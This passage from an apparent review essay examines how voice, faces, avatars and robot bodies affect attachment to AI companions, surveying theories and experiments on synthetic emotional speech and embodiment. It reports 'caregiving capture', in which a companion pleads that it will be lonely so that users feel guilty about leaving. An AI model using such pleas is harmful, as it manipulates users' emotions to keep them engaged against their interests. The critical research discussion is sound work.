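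*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) cites evidence that people infer feelings, social understanding and a moral sense from a robot's facial features, but infer the ability to act on the world from its arms and hands. Adding hands to a robot might therefore make it look more useful without making people more attached to it. Phillips and de Visser also expect people to revise their first impressions as they watch how the robot behaves, so its behaviour has to support any expectation of sympathy that its face creates.

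### Attachment and caregiving

According to attachment theory, stress or discomfort sets off an inborn drive to seek someone reliable and protective, and relief strengthens the tie to whoever provides it. De Freitas argues that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects", meaning they provoke this response unusually strongly. They respond, seem to empathise, validate feelings, appear not to judge and, unlike friends and partners, are always available.

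Voice and body are not among these features, although they could contribute to several. The theory therefore gives more weight to how a system treats its user than to how human it seems. Users should become more attached to a text companion that remembers their bad week and asks about it than to an assistant with a beautiful voice that has forgotten it.

Closeness to a machine depends on access to it. People can carry a phone app anywhere, and in 14 interviews cited by De Freitas, some Replika users had made the app part of their lunch or bedtime routine. Speech lets people use an app when they can't type, such as while driving or cooking. A robot may feel closer when it is in the same room, but most owners can't take it to work.

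A safe haven has to comfort people when they are upset. De Freitas cites an experiment in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, mainly because people felt heard. If feeling heard is the mechanism, an expressive voice should help only when its tone suits what the user has just said. In another study he reports, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion did. The human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

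According to attachment theory, a secure base should make people bolder elsewhere in their lives. De Freitas cites a study in which college students who used a wellness companion app for six weeks felt more connected to their university than students without it. Researchers rarely compare such gains with those from other forms of support, which might do just as much. Nothing in the theory suggests that a voice would matter much, unless it made the companion's encouragement more believable.

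Separation distress requires an attachment to something in particular. Users attached to a companion should want that companion back, whereas users who only like being comforted should accept any equally good replacement. A distinctive voice makes it easier to notice that the companion is gone. If users happily switched whenever a better product came along, that would count against the theory. One review argues that even if users do grieve, it is debatable whether the bond is true attachment.

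De Freitas adds a second drive, caregiving, which motivates people to protect someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. An AI companion that says it will be lonely can trigger this drive as well as the user's own need for comfort. A user who leaves then loses a source of comfort and also feels that they are abandoning someone, an effect De Freitas calls caregiving capture.

He describes this as unique to AI companions, which seems too strong, since he credits pets and people with the same power in his own comparison. Children looked after the few pixels of a Tamagotchi, a pocket toy launched in 1996, because the virtual pet "died" within half a day if they didn't. The toy also shows that a machine can prompt caregiving with very little humanlike presentation. A trembling voice or a drooping robot head might strengthen the effect, but a written plea could be enough.

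De Freitas makes two testable predictions. First, increasing users' attachment to an AI, for example through personalisation or repeated conversations, should make its pleas to stay more effective. Second, users who feel responsible for an AI should withdraw more from other people, even when researchers control for how much comfort they take from it. If comfort explained all of the withdrawal, caregiving would add nothing to the theory.

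### Liking and wanting

People usually want the things they like, but wanting and liking can occur separately. Liking is the pleasure of having something, while wanting is the motivation to get it. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson developed this distinction from the late 1980s through research on food and addictive drugs. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food but still made the facial movements that go with enjoying sugar. By contrast, people with an addiction can crave a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

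Wanting can persist after enjoyment fades because it becomes tied to cues. Suppose a user enjoys talking to an expressive assistant every night before bed. After a month, the jokes and warm tone are familiar, so she enjoys it less. But getting into bed now triggers the urge to open the app, before she has considered whether she feels like talking.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that ratings of enjoyment could fall over several weeks while the urge to return stays the same or grows. If both fell together, ordinary boredom would be a better explanation. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people's ratings of a chatbot's likability and of their intimacy with it fell with each conversation. The study shows that liking declined but provides little evidence about wanting, because the researchers had asked participants to keep coming back. A month-long randomised trial measured both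 liking and wanting.

The distinction also limits what researchers can learn from a satisfaction survey. A high score shows that users like a voice today, but someone who wants it against their better judgement could give it a low score. However, applying the theory here relies on an analogy, because people get information and company from conversation as well as pleasure. Someone may return to an AI they no longer much enjoy because it is useful.

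### Why a more human form might weaken the bond

The roboticist Masahiro Mori argued in a 1970 essay that making a robot more humanlike increases people's affinity for it only up to a point. When a robot looks almost human, small flaws become disturbing and affinity drops sharply, a drop Mori called the uncanny valley. Affinity rises again only as the likeness becomes nearly perfect. One of his examples was a prosthetic hand that looks real until someone shakes it and finds it cold and limp. He thought movement would deepen the valley, and he advised designers to stop short of a close human likeness.

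The uncanny valley theory would fail if affinity rose steadily across a series of robots from plainly mechanical to almost human. But it is hard to agree on such a series, because human likeness isn't a single scale. Phillips and de Visser point out that a robot can have a very detailed face and no body. Without an agreed series, it is too easy to decide after a robot proves unpopular that it was in the valley. *More Human Than Human* (Złotowski, Proudfoot and Bartneck, 2013) asks in its subtitle whether the curve really matters. Whether it matters for attachment also depends on time, because Mori described an immediate reaction, and people might get used to a face that unsettled them on the first day.

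A more precise explanation is that people dislike mismatched cues, such as a lifelike face with a flat synthetic voice, or a childish face with the voice of a middle-aged newsreader. Phillips and de Visser include inconsistent and incomplete cues among the reasons people may fail to see anything human in a robot designed to look human. If this explanation is right, people should prefer a mechanical-looking robot with a mechanical voice to the same robot with a flawless human voice, even though the second has more human features. The simplest version of the social-actors account would predict the opposite.

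A system's voice can also suggest more ability than the system has. A voice that catches its breath and laughs at the right moment suggests a speaker who understands the conversation. If the system then forgets the user's name, the failure may seem worse than it would with a flat voice, because the user expected more. Better prosody could therefore make a weak system less likeable, even if it would help a capable one.

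A fixed voice or body may also leave less to the imagination. In *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech*, Lee and Nass describe how people reading a text imagine a speaker, whereas recorded speech engages the imagination differently because the voice is already there. In 1996, the communication researcher Joseph Walther made a related argument that people who know each other only through text may fill the gaps with flattering guesses and end up closer than if they had met.

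A user who has typed to a companion for six months may have imagined its voice, age and laugh. If the company then adds speech, the companion may not sound the way the user imagined. If this mismatch matters, long-standing text users should react worse to the new voice than newcomers do, and letting them choose the voice should make the change easier. If everyone prefers the voice from the start, the idea is wrong or the effect is too small to matter.

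### What each theory predicts

Most of these theories predate today's AI voices, so many entries in the table extend them to cases their originators did not discuss. Each entry assumes that the system's words, memory and abilities stay the same. The comparison between text and expressive voice is the most informative, because the theories disagree there about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

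| Theory | Text | Neutral voice | Expressive voice | Avatar | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social actors | Some social habits | Stronger | Stronger still | A face adds more | Strongest, perhaps only while new |
| Three-factor theory | Mind seen mainly by those who want company | Seems more like a person | Seems more able to feel | Face suggests feelings | Arms and hands suggest the ability to act |
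| Attachment | Strong if caring and available | Little change, easier access | Stronger if users feel heard | Little change | Close at home, absent elsewhere |
| Caregiving | Written pleas can work | Little change | Distress more convincing | Distress visible | Probably strongest |
| Liking and wanting | Habit can outlast enjoyment | Same | More early enjoyment, which may fade | Same as expressive voice | Same, with more novelty to lose |
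| Uncanny valley | No valley | Little risk | Risk if almost human | Drop if almost human | Deeper drop, because it moves |
| Mismatch | Few cues to clash | Suits a limited system | Disappoints if ability lags | Face and voice can clash | Most cues to clash |
| Limits on imagination | Strongest bond | Weaker | Weaker, unless the voice suits the user | Weaker still | Weakest |

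## Short experiments on expressive voices

An expressive voice can make a system feel personal only if listeners notice the expression in it. Researchers often test this with sentences that have no emotional content, so that the voice is the only clue to emotion, and then ask what people think of the speaker. Most sessions last less than half an hour.

### Hearing the intended emotion

Fan and Liu (2025), in *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, chose 20 plain Mandarin sentences, such as "The package will arrive today." Trained speakers recorded them in happy, sad, angry, fearful and neutral voices, and the speech synthesiser Seed-TTS produced the same set. Thirty-eight people at a Chinese university each heard a selection of the clips and picked one of the five labels for each. They chose the intended emotion for 79.82% of the human clips and 72.65% of the synthetic ones, compared with 20%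 expected from guessing.

The gap was wide for sadness (81.87% against 69.85%) and fear (69.47% against 61.08%), and small for anger and happiness. This is a problem for companion AI, because comforting someone calls for subdued tones more often than angry or happy ones. Listeners found the human and synthetic clips equally intense, but they rated the human ones about 5.5 out of 7 for naturalness and the synthetic ones about 4.

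Clips with more jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in a voice's pitch and loudness, tended to sound more natural. Fan and Liu suggest that a slightly rough voice is more believable than a clean one. But if they pooled human and synthetic clips, the pattern might only show that human recordings are both rougher and more natural. Adding roughness to a synthetic voice would be a better test.

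Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A barrier or a booster?*, copied emotion from one voice to another. A broadcasting student performed neutral Mandarin sentences in four emotions. Software then made synthetic versions, some of them in the voice of a person the listeners knew, who had recorded the sentences only in a neutral tone. It calculated the new pitch at each moment like this:

new pitch = *c* × (performer's pitch − performer's neutral average) + new speaker's neutral average

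The number *c* sets how much of the emotion carries over. Suppose the performer averages 220 hertz when neutral and rises to 300 on an excited word. If the new speaker averages 180 hertz and *c* is 1, the synthetic voice rises to 260 on that word. If *c* is 0, it stays at 180 and loses the excitement.

The 17 listeners recognised happiness, sadness and anger more accurately and more quickly in the human voice. They showed no reliable difference for fear, although Fan and Liu had found a clear one. Seventeen people are too few to show that there is no difference, and accuracy for fear was also higher for the human voice, so the two studies may not conflict.

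Knowing the person behind the synthetic voice helped listeners recognise happiness but no other emotion, and it slowed their responses to fear. Xu and colleagues suggest that a synthetic copy of a familiar voice may fall into the uncanny valley when it sounds frightened. However, they did not ask listeners whether the clips disturbed them, and heart-rate measurements showed no difference. Still, the result counts against assuming that emotions will be easier to recognise in a copy of a familiar voice.

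### Attractiveness, trust and the label "AI"

People can recognise an emotion in a voice without liking the speaker. In *Attractive synthetic voices*, Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri (2025) had 75 American adults listen to one sentence, "Kids are talking by the door", spoken by four human and four synthetic voices, each in four emotional styles. Listeners rated how attractive each clip sounded and how much they would like to interact with the speaker, on scales from 1 to 7.

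Human voices scored higher than synthetic ones on attractiveness (4.28 against 3.45) and on willingness to interact (4.10 against 3.49). Listeners rated clips they heard as happy higher than clips they heard as having no clear emotion, and rated clips they heard as sad or angry lower. This held for both human and synthetic voices, so emotion in synthetic speech seems to affect listeners in much the same way as emotion in human speech.

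Listeners rated the sad voice lower even though it was as expressive as the happy one, so the result does not show that people like expressive voices in general. It also does not mean that an assistant should always sound cheerful. Nothing about children by a door would make a speaker sad, but a user who has just lost a job might find a cheerful reply grotesque.

Averages also hide wide disagreement among listeners. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, listeners agreed with one another at only 0.18 on attractiveness and 0.21 on willingness to interact. When they rated some clips a second time, they agreed with their own earlier ratings at 0.71 and 0.77. People evidently have stable but different tastes in voices, which is a good argument for letting users choose.

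Bruder and colleagues did not mention computers until after listeners had rated the clips, so no label lowered the synthetic voices' scores. When asked afterward which clips were synthetic, listeners correctly identified 85.6% of the human clips and 55.2% of the synthetic ones. The researchers generated the synthetic clips in December 2022, and speech synthesis has improved so much since then that listeners would probably do worse with today's voices.

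Most users of voice assistants know that they are talking to a machine, and this knowledge can matter more than how the voice sounds. In their second study, Fan and Liu told 26 people that all the voices they would hear were human and 27 others that all were AI, but both groups heard a mixture. Each clip came with a short scenario, such as a colleague criticising a project or someone asking for a donation.

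People who believed the speaker was human rated trust 1.16 points higher and empathy 1.25 points higher on 7-point scales, even when the clips were identical. They were also more willing to donate or take advice. This belief affected trust most when the speaker sounded angry and least when the speaker sounded happy. Sad speech drew only about 0.4 points more empathy than angry speech, so the belief affected empathy more than this change of tone did. Studies in which listeners think they may be hearing a person could therefore overstate the effects of an openly artificial voice.

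Listeners don't always rate synthetic voices below human ones. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, they rated generic AI voices slightly more trustworthy than human voices (57.9 against 53.8) and considerably more dominant (58.1 against 40.4). Clones of particular people's voices also sounded more dominant than human voices, but not reliably more trustworthy. Perhaps the generic voices scored well because companies choose stock voices for their appeal, while a clone sounds like the person it copies.

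### Personality and the matching effect

People tend to like those who resemble them, a pattern psychologists call similarity-attraction. In *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?*, Nass and Lee (2001) tested whether this pattern extends to an obviously synthetic voice. Introverted and extroverted participants visited a bookselling website and heard a voice set to sound either introverted or extroverted.

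Participants recognised the personality in the voice and preferred the one like their own. They also had a higher opinion of the book reviews and the reviewer when the voice matched their personality. The finding fits the theory that people treat computers as social actors, since the voice was obviously artificial and its personality had nothing to do with the books. It also suggested that a company could easily personalise a voice by giving each customer a short questionnaire and adjusting the voice to suit.

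Researchers in 2001 had to build a personality by adjusting features of the voice, which may produce a caricature. Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026) started from real people in *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*. They gave online volunteers a personality questionnaire and received usable recordings from 11 of them. From these 11, they selected the most introverted and most extroverted man and woman, and copied their voices with a commercial synthesiser. 388 students on a computing course heard either the two male voices or the two female voices read a nearly five-minute passage about job burnout, and rated how extroverted each voice sounded.

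Students clearly distinguished the extroverted female voice from the introverted one but could not tell the male voices apart, even though the two men had scored 1 and 7 on a 7-point extroversion scale. The introverted man's Southern accent may have masked other cues. Because the study used only one voice for each combination of gender and personality, it can't show that extroversion is generally easier to hear in women.

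Some students also seemed to project their own personality onto the first voice they heard. Male students' extroversion correlated only weakly (0.15) with the extroversion they heard in that voice, accounting for about 2% of the variation in their ratings. There was no reliable correlation among female students, a much smaller group, or in either group's ratings of the second voice, which students appeared to judge against the first.

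Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*, then tested how much people liked the same four voices. They had 146 students listen to two of the voices and rate each on a standard questionnaire about robots. To keep the comparison clean, they analysed only the first voice each student heard. The extroverted female voice scored 3.35 out of 5 for likeability and the introverted one 2.79, while the male voices scored about the same as each other.

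The results did not support similarity-attraction, under which more outgoing students should have liked the extroverted voices more and the introverted voices less. Students' own extroversion had almost no correlation with how much they liked the extroverted voices (−0.02), and more outgoing students tended to like the introverted voices more (0.28). Hackney and colleagues examined these subgroups only after their main analysis, so the reversal needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

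The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting whether listeners prefer voices with personalities similar to their own. Listeners can't be drawn to a similar personality they don't hear, and in the earlier study they had not heard it in the male voices, so only the female pair could test the idea fairly. The students listened to a monologue about burnout, which may suit some voices better than others regardless of who is listening.

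The Hackney papers review other studies, with mixed results. Braun and colleagues (2019) found that drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs. Maxim and colleagues (2023) varied how extroverted a virtual human sounded in a session on mental wellness and found no benefit from matching the user's personality. On this evidence, matching a voice to its user's personality is an unreliable way to make the voice likeable. Matching may work when the personality is exaggerated enough for everyone to hear, as it perhaps was in 2001.

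### When a livelier voice is worse

A voice can suit one task and irritate people in another. In *EmojiVoice*, Tuttösí, Mehta and colleagues (2025) built a robot voice that uses emojis as style labels. A speaker recorded short phrases to fit each of 11 emojis, from a slight smile to an eye-roll, and the researchers trained a small synthesiser on the recordings. A language model can then add an emoji to each phrase it writes, and the robot speaks the phrase in that style.

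One experiment compared a flat voice, a pleasant voice that always used the slight smile emoji, and a varied voice that changed emoji from phrase to phrase. Twenty-four people watched a robot help a researcher with a coffee machine, then heard a robot tell a fairy tale. They scored each voice out of 10.

| Task and rating | Flat voice | Pleasant voice | Varied voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper: how expressive | 1.71 | 5.71 | 7.42 |
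| Helper: how suitable | 4.54 | 6.96 | 5.25 |
| Story: how expressive | 2.95 | 4.04 | 7.75 |
| Story: how suitable | 4.17 | 5.29 | 6.08 |

Listeners found the varied voice the most expressive both times, but as a helper they preferred the pleasant one. They described the varied voice as "a bit sassy" and "like a robot that is judging you". For the story most of them preferred the varied voice, and one said that the pleasant voice had been interesting at first but became boring. (The suitability scores of those two voices for storytelling were too close to separate statistically.)

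The personality people hear in a voice depends on the situation as well as the sound. The flat voice seemed "tired and depressed" when the robot was supposed to be helping, but neutral when it was reading aloud. Three people in each task preferred the flat voice anyway, because they thought robots should sound robotic.

Two features of the design weaken the contrast. Everyone heard the voices in the same order, and the preferred voice came last in both tasks (the pleasant voice for the helper and the varied voice for the story). Some of the preference could be for whichever voice people had heard most recently. The helper's script was also peculiar, because the researchers had asked a language model to use every emoji at least once. The robot therefore said things like "Seriously, Alex? Did you forget to plug it in?", and a voice that fully expressed the scorn in that line was bound to seem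 rude.

Eight other people played a storytelling game with the system, taking turns to add sentences. The language model chose the emojis itself, sometimes badly. The system announced in a laughing voice that a princess had fallen deeper into addiction, which one player found funny but "really inappropriate". Another player enjoyed an absurdly mournful line because it seemed ironic. A more expressive voice makes a misjudged emotion more obvious, so its success depends on how well the model chooses emotions.

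Expression can also help by fitting the surroundings. Tuttösí's doctoral thesis, *I Know You're Listening* (2025), found that raising a robot's pitch in noisy, energetic places made it seem more appropriate and more aware of where it was. This adapts the voice to the place rather than personalising it for the listener, but it could easily give people the impression that the robot was paying attention to them.

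### Answering emotion and feeling close

A good reply to an upset person doesn't have to sound upset. In *Neutral by Default?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual roles to find out how people would answer. Fifty online participants, half of them women, heard an agent speak angrily about a betrayal, sadly about suffering children, or fearfully after finding a body in the woods. Taking the agent's role, they had up to 20 seconds to reply aloud and calm or comfort the speaker.

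Software classified the emotion in each reply from its sound, and neutral was the most common label. People seldom answered anger with anger. Men's replies were mostly neutral, while women's more often sounded sad or happy. Ma and colleagues interpret this as women sharing the agent's feeling and then offering some encouragement. Women also spoke faster when replying to the frightened agent than to the sad one.

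These recordings are weaker evidence than they may seem of how an agent's tone affects its users. Participants had been told to comfort someone, and people might respond quite differently to a distressed machine on instinct. Every agent told a grim story, and no group heard the same story in a neutral voice, so the effects of tone and story can't be separated. No human judges checked the software's labels. The differences in speed and tone colour only just reached statistical significance.

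Ma and colleagues recommend a neutral opening as a safe default for voice assistants. That is plausible, but they recorded only how people reply and did not test how an upset person would react to those replies.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, measured how users responded to a chatbot, although in typed chat. Each of 115 people had 18 exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. For the rest, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) in the same way.

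The table gives the rise in ratings, on 7-point scales, when a quality went from minimal to maximal.

| Quality | Closeness | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.76 | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | 0.41 | No reliable change | 2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | 0.27 | 0.49 | No reliable change |

Warmth increased closeness the most, and both kinds of empathy increased it slightly. Sharing a user's feelings made the chatbot seem closer and more human but no more trustworthy. Nearly all the gains came between the minimal and medium settings, and more warmth or empathy beyond that rarely made a reliable difference. This resembles the preference for a pleasant helper over a theatrical one and suggests that designers may get most of the benefit from moderate friendliness. But the minimal setting was deliberately cold or inept, so the gains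 may partly reflect people's dislike of a bad chatbot.

The finding about cognitive empathy has another caveat. When the researchers raised the chatbot's cognitive empathy from minimal to maximal, participants' ratings of that empathy rose by only 0.31, while their ratings of its competence rose by 0.80. People may have felt closer to the chatbot because its answers seemed better, not because it seemed to understand them.

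Participants did not feel very close even to the warmer chatbots. In the warmth and competence group, closeness averaged 2.51 out of 7 for personal topics and 1.68 for factual ones. The topic affected closeness about as much as the chatbot's warmth did.

### Separating tone from words, and liking from attachment

A text-only chatbot can evidently create some closeness through its words, so it is hard to attribute a spoken system's success to its tone. In the virtual reality experiment by Jeong and colleagues, for example, the avatar built more rapport when it used different words in the same voice.

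Researchers can isolate tone quite easily in recordings. For *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026), 66 people listened to synthetic sentences in which pitch variation, loudness and duration each had two settings, giving eight versions of the same words. Any consistent difference between these versions must come mainly from prosody. In other experiments, even materials that seem neutral can convey emotion through wording as well as tone. Fan and Liu made their synthesiser sound emotional partly by adding interjections such as "oh" and "ah", which convey emotion themselves.

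Live conversation is harder to control because users say different things. One solution is to have a language model write every reply without information about which voice will read it. This is simple in a cascaded voice system, but a speech-to-speech model asked for a warmer voice may also produce warmer words.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2022), which Bruder and colleagues describe, came close to testing tone alone in conversation. Zhu's team varied how expressive an Alexa chatbot's voice was. The people talking to it noticed the difference but did not find the expressive version more human, likeable or engaging. Expressiveness had more influence on people who only listened to the conversations.

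Most experiments in this field use listeners who rate clips or watch someone else talk to a robot. People in a conversation have other things to attend to besides the voice. One player of the robot storytelling game wanted to carry on because the game was funny, and added, "I didn't really consider the voice." Ratings by bystanders may therefore exaggerate the effect of expressive speech on the people who use it.

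None of these studies lasted long enough to observe attachment. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of research on spoken AI, warns that ratings of a voice's appropriateness in short sessions do not predict how a relationship with it will develop. Opinions can shift even within a session. In the study by Bruder and colleagues, attractiveness ratings rose by about 0.008 points per clip, or a quarter of a point over the 32 clips, possibly because listeners were getting used to the voices. By contrast, one listener began to find the pleasant storyteller boring before the end of a two-minute fairy tale. To learn whether people warm to a voice or tire of it over time, researchers would have to assign voices at random and find out weeks later whether people still turn to them when upset, and whether they would mind losing them.

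## Experiments on faces, avatars and robots

The claim that a body makes an AI feel more personal can rest on three different comparisons: a talking face with a voice alone, an expressive face with a still one, or a robot in the room with the same character on a screen. Finding an effect in one comparison doesn't guarantee an effect in another. For instance, if people simply pay more attention to anything with a face, a face will help even if its expression never changes and it has no physical body.

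### Adding a face and making it expressive

In *Effects of Emotional Expressiveness of a Female Digital Human on Loneliness, Stress*, Loveys, Sagar and colleagues (2021) tested both the presence of a face and its expressions in one randomised trial. They recruited 198 adults in Auckland, about two-thirds of them students, and analysed data from 195. Each participant spent 15 minutes alone with Holly, an animated young woman whose head and shoulders appeared on a laptop. In an exercise psychologists use to make strangers feel close, the two took turns answering 28 increasingly intimate questions, from "What is your name?" to "Describe the last time you felt lonely."

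The six versions of Holly combined an emotional face, a neutral face or no face (a black screen) with an emotional or neutral voice. A voice actor recorded each sentence of the script both ways, so Holly's words were the same in every version, a control that live experiments often lack. The emotional versions mostly conveyed compassion and joy. The neutral face still blinked, moved its head and raised its eyebrows.

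The table gives the averages that the researchers reported for women and men after the conversation.

| Outcome | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (0 to 100) | No face 26.7, neutral face 13.6 | No face 15.8, neutral face 26.9 |
| Stress (1 to 100) | No face 35.0, neutral face 24.1 | No face 17.6, neutral face 34.4, emotional face 33.1 |
| Closeness to Holly (0 to 36) | Neutral voice 16.5, emotional voice 19.2 | Emotional voice 15.7 |
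| Feeling supported (0 to 100) | Emotional voice 62.2 | Neutral voice 68.0, emotional voice 56.3 |
| Seeing Holly as caring (up to 50) | Neutral voice 27.1, emotional voice 30.9 | Emotional voice 28.0 |

The effect of having a face depended on the participant's gender. Women felt less lonely after talking to the neutral face than after talking to the black screen. Men felt about half as stressed with the black screen as with either face. Since Holly was always a young woman, the trial can't show whether men dislike confiding in faces generally or found this one awkward to confide in. A male version might have produced quite different results.

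Holly's facial expressions made no reliable difference to any of these outcomes. Participants did notice them, rating the emotional face 53 out of 100 for expressiveness and the neutral face 40, but they rated the black screen 55. A nearly still face may make a voice seem less expressive, while listeners who see no face can imagine one that suits the voice. The expressions were also deliberately subtle, and Holly showed emotion only while speaking. To show everyone in a group the same amount of emotion, the researchers had switched off Holly's ability to mirror people's expressions, so it couldn't return a smile.

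The emotional voice made Holly seem more caring, but people felt less supported than with the neutral voice (average scores of 59.2 and 65.8). Loveys and colleagues suggest this was because Holly could sound sad about its own invented memory and then show no reaction to a participant's real one. The emotional voice also increased participants' skin conductance, a sign of arousal that can accompany pleasure or discomfort, but did not reliably change their heart rate or skin temperature.

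Some of the conclusions about gender are stronger than the data support. Women felt closer to the emotional Holly than men did, but the difference between the two voices among women fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also conclude that women felt more supported by the emotional voice, but only men clearly preferred one voice on this measure. The overall averages imply that women rated the neutral voice about 64 for support, slightly higher than the 62 they gave the emotional one.

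The trial also ran 56 tests, covering seven possible effects on each of eight outcomes. About three would reach significance by chance if neither Holly's design nor gender mattered, and seven did. The opposite effects of a face on men's and women's stress and loneliness had the strongest statistical support, so they are the best candidates for replication. Two of the five authors worked at Soul Machines, a company that makes digital humans, although the mixed results do not clearly favor its products.

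Later work has been more favorable to expressive agents. *Botson* (Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Mishra and colleagues in which a language model chose the emotions an agent displayed. Users preferred this agent to one that displayed none. If the model chose emotions to fit the conversation, this result would be consistent with the idea that Holly's expressions failed because they did not respond to the user. But a preference between two agents is much weaker evidence than a change in loneliness or closeness, and no one seems to have repeated the Auckland trial with an expressive face that responds to the user.

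### Putting a robot in the room

*Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) reviewed 65 experiments from 2003 to 2017. Each compared a physically present robot, or another strongly embodied agent, with a virtual or less embodied one. The results entirely favoured the physical version in 63.1% of the experiments and were mixed but mostly favourable to it in another 15.4%. Of the rest, 15.4% showed no difference and 6.1% favoured the alternative, both as shares of all 65 experiments.

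The benefits appeared both in what people thought of the agent and in how well they did a task with it. Physical robots improved people's perceptions in 43 of the 57 experiments that measured them, made no difference in seven and worsened them in seven. They improved task performance in 37 experiments, made no difference in 12 and worsened it in three. (The review gives the number of performance experiments as 57, but these counts add up to 52.)

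A tally like this counts a tiny benefit the same as a large one. Twenty-four of the experiments had fewer than 30 participants, and small experiments are easier to publish when they find an effect, so the true success rate is probably lower. Deng and colleagues also note that most studies in the field involve short interactions, in which a robot's appearance matters most. Over a longer period, people learn what the robot can do and revise their expectations.

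Physical robots can be more persuasive than virtual agents. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, an agent asked people to move books and then made odder requests, such as throwing books in the bin. People complied more often when the agent was a physical robot than when it was virtual. But people may obey a robot because it is standing next to them, without feeling attached to it.

Evidence about people's feelings is more mixed. Andriella and colleagues cite a study by Kwak and colleagues in which children felt more empathy for a robot than for its on-screen counterpart. They also report that people in a study by Lee and colleagues thought better of a robot, and felt its social presence more strongly, when it was physically there. In a game study, a robot in the room produced more arousal and a stronger wish to play again than a projection of it on the wall. In another, children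 found the physical and virtual versions about equally attractive and involving, and enjoyed the physical one more only when it used gestures. This suggests that a physical body may increase enjoyment only if the robot uses it.

Questionnaires may miss part of the effect. Deng and colleagues describe a study by Segura and colleagues in which people chose a robot more often than a virtual version of it. They also found the robot less annoying, yet their ratings of the two did not reflect this preference. Segura and colleagues concluded that a body helps most when the relationship matters, as with a companion at home. They thought a disembodied agent should be enough for giving out information or getting people to reveal personal details. The Auckland men who confided in a black screen may be an example of this.

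Evidence that a robot's physical presence increases trust is mixed. Andriella and colleagues cite a study by Van Maris and colleagues that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, and another by Kontogiorgos and colleagues that found none between a robot and a smart speaker. Participants in the Van Maris study trusted the robot more in later sessions, but people often come to trust things as they get used to them, so the robot's body may not be the cause. In health care, by contrast, people trusted robots more than tablet interfaces and were more likely to follow the robots' instructions. But a robot and a tablet differ in much more than physical presence, so this result contradicts the others less directly than it may seem to.

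In the Kontogiorgos study, people were more willing to keep using the robot than the speaker after the system had failed, even though they trusted the two about equally. They may have found it easier to forgive something with a body, or found the robot more interesting. Either way, a company could keep users of a faulty product by giving it a body, without making it more reliable. A body might also prolong a relationship that repeated failures would otherwise end, but a much longer experiment would be needed to establish that.

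A body can also increase the benefit of real personalisation. Leyzberg and colleagues compared personalised tutoring from a physical robot, a virtual character and a voice alone. Students learned most from the robot. Since all three versions were personalised, the advantage came from the robot's presence rather than a better fit to the student. Students might still easily have thought the robot understood them better.

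### Comparing the voice with the body

Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) varied both voice and body in *Talking body* to see which had more influence. They made three-minute videos of a woman planning a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. In half of them Otto was a smart speaker, and in the rest it was Epi, a humanoid robot with lights in its eyes and mouth.

Otto had one of four male voices: a basic synthetic voice, a more advanced AI voice, a human recording, or the same recording distorted to sound robotic. The researchers recruited 800 people online, 100 for each combination, and showed each person one video. So many viewers complained about the distorted voice that the researchers left it out of their main analysis.

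The voice affected how viewers saw Otto more than the body did. The difference in perceived human-likeness between the human voice and the basic synthetic one was about four times the difference between the two bodies. Unexpectedly, viewers rated the speaker as slightly more humanlike than the robot. More humanlike voices made Otto seem more alive and likeable, while the body had no reliable effect on either.

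Neither voice nor body had a reliable effect on trust. The researchers measured trust in two ways, one suited to people (competence, benevolence and integrity) and one suited to machines (functionality, helpfulness and reliability), and the two gave similar results. But Otto completed the booking in every video, and median trust was 5 or 6 out of 7 in every group, so a warmer voice or a friendlier body had little room to raise it.

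The robot, Epi, was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Viewers never shared a room with it, and it communicated mainly through its lights, so the study tested the look of a fairly inexpressive robot rather than the effect of its physical presence. Haresamudram and colleagues cite earlier work in which physical robots with voices seemed more humanlike than voice-only assistants. They also cite a study of banking chatbots in which an intelligent agent with a badly designed appearance seemed less human than an equally intelligent one with no body. A similar effect may help explain why Epi scored lower than a loudspeaker.

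The results are also a weak test of the theory that people dislike mismatched cues. If a mechanical body suits a mechanical voice, improving the voice should have helped the speaker and the robot by different amounts, but it helped them about equally. A lifelike face with a crude voice would be a stronger test, since neither a speaker nor a robot with glowing eyes looks much like a person.

In a live pilot, a robot's poor voice may have offset the advantages of its body. Abu-raddaha and colleagues built Botson, a small robot that matches the emotion of its replies with gestures such as waving or dancing. Six people worked on a crossword with Botson and with a voice-only version of ChatGPT, both using GPT-4o. They rated ChatGPT more helpful (4.33 against 2.83 out of 5) and trusted the two equally. Half of them found the robot more fun. But Botson had a robotic voice and required users to press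 a button before speaking, while ChatGPT sounded natural and let the conversation flow. The sample is too small to settle much, and these differences make it hard to isolate the effect of the robot's body.

### Making a companion from a cherished object

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deco*, based a digital companion on an object that the user already loved, whereas most robots and avatars look the same to every user until someone changes the settings. Their app, Deco, turns photographs of an item such as a soft toy into a pixel-art character on the user's phone. The app leaves the physical toy unchanged and treats the toy and the character as one companion.

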